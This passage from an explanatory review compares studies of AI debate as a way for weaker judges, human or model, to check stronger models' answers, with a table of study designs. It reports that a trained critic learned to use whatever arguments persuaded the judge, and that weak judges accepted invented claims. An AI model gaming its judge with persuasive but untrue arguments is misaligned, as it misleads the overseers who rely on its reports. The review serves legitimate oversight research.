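Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. When the researchers planted a general belief that was true in half the cases and false in the rest, GPT-4o gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained only about one point each. A model's response to debate in one condition therefore does not reliably predict its response in another.

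Despite the study's title, five of the six AI judges in the table were far more accurate than people after the debate. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had less to learn from the debate and more correct answers that it could overturn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly proposes that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would also explain the large gains that Khan and colleagues found. The evidence suggests that a person judging an unfamiliar subject may learn more from two opposed arguments than from one, but it doesn't favour replacing a well-informed model with a person.

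### How these settings differ from competitive error detection

| Study | Sides | Debaters | Judge | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, competitive debate | Both assigned | Prompted | Usually one of the debating models | The better model alone |
| Khan and colleagues | Both assigned | Prompted, some optimised to persuade | People or weaker models without the information | Simple baselines |
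| Elasky and colleagues | Proposer and critic choose | Prompted | Weaker model | Consultancy, judge alone |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Proposer chooses, critic gains by attacking | Trained | Weaker model | Training without a critic |
| Gould and colleagues | Proposer chooses, critic must attack | Prompted, then selected | Weaker models | Selection without a critic |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Both assigned | Prompted | People and models | Judge before debate, consultancy |

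Debate can still help when sides are assigned, since people gained from debates in which one side had to defend a false statement. But assigning sides removes the information a judge would get from a critic free to give its own verdict, and this loss is greatest when one debater is much better than the judge at checking answers, as DeepSeek-R1 was on RealMistake's maths problems. Under the rules used by Elasky and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 could have told GPT-4o mini what it believed about every answer, but the competitive rules made it argue against its own verdict on many of them.

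Trained debaters are no safer than prompted ones for error detection. The DeepMind team's training improved the proposer's answers, as intended, but the critic learned to use whatever arguments persuaded the judge. An error check depends on arguments like the critic's, and a better proposer doesn't help because the answer under review already exists. These results therefore give little reason to expect that more practice would make competition work better in an error check.

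A weak judge can gain more from a critic than a strong judge can, but it is less able to check the critic's claims. The weakest judges summarised such claims or accepted invented ones. In most of the debates on RealMistake, one debater was a copy of the judge, so that debater could add little. A team choosing a judge could first test it alone on labelled answers and compare its score with the critic's. If the critic doesn't score clearly higher, a debate is of little use.

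The same debate can look helpful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Without a planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate. Debate finished 2.4 points ahead of consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance, but the judge would have done better without either. Chen and colleagues compare debate with the better model working alone, which is a harder test and the right one for anyone who could ask that model directly.
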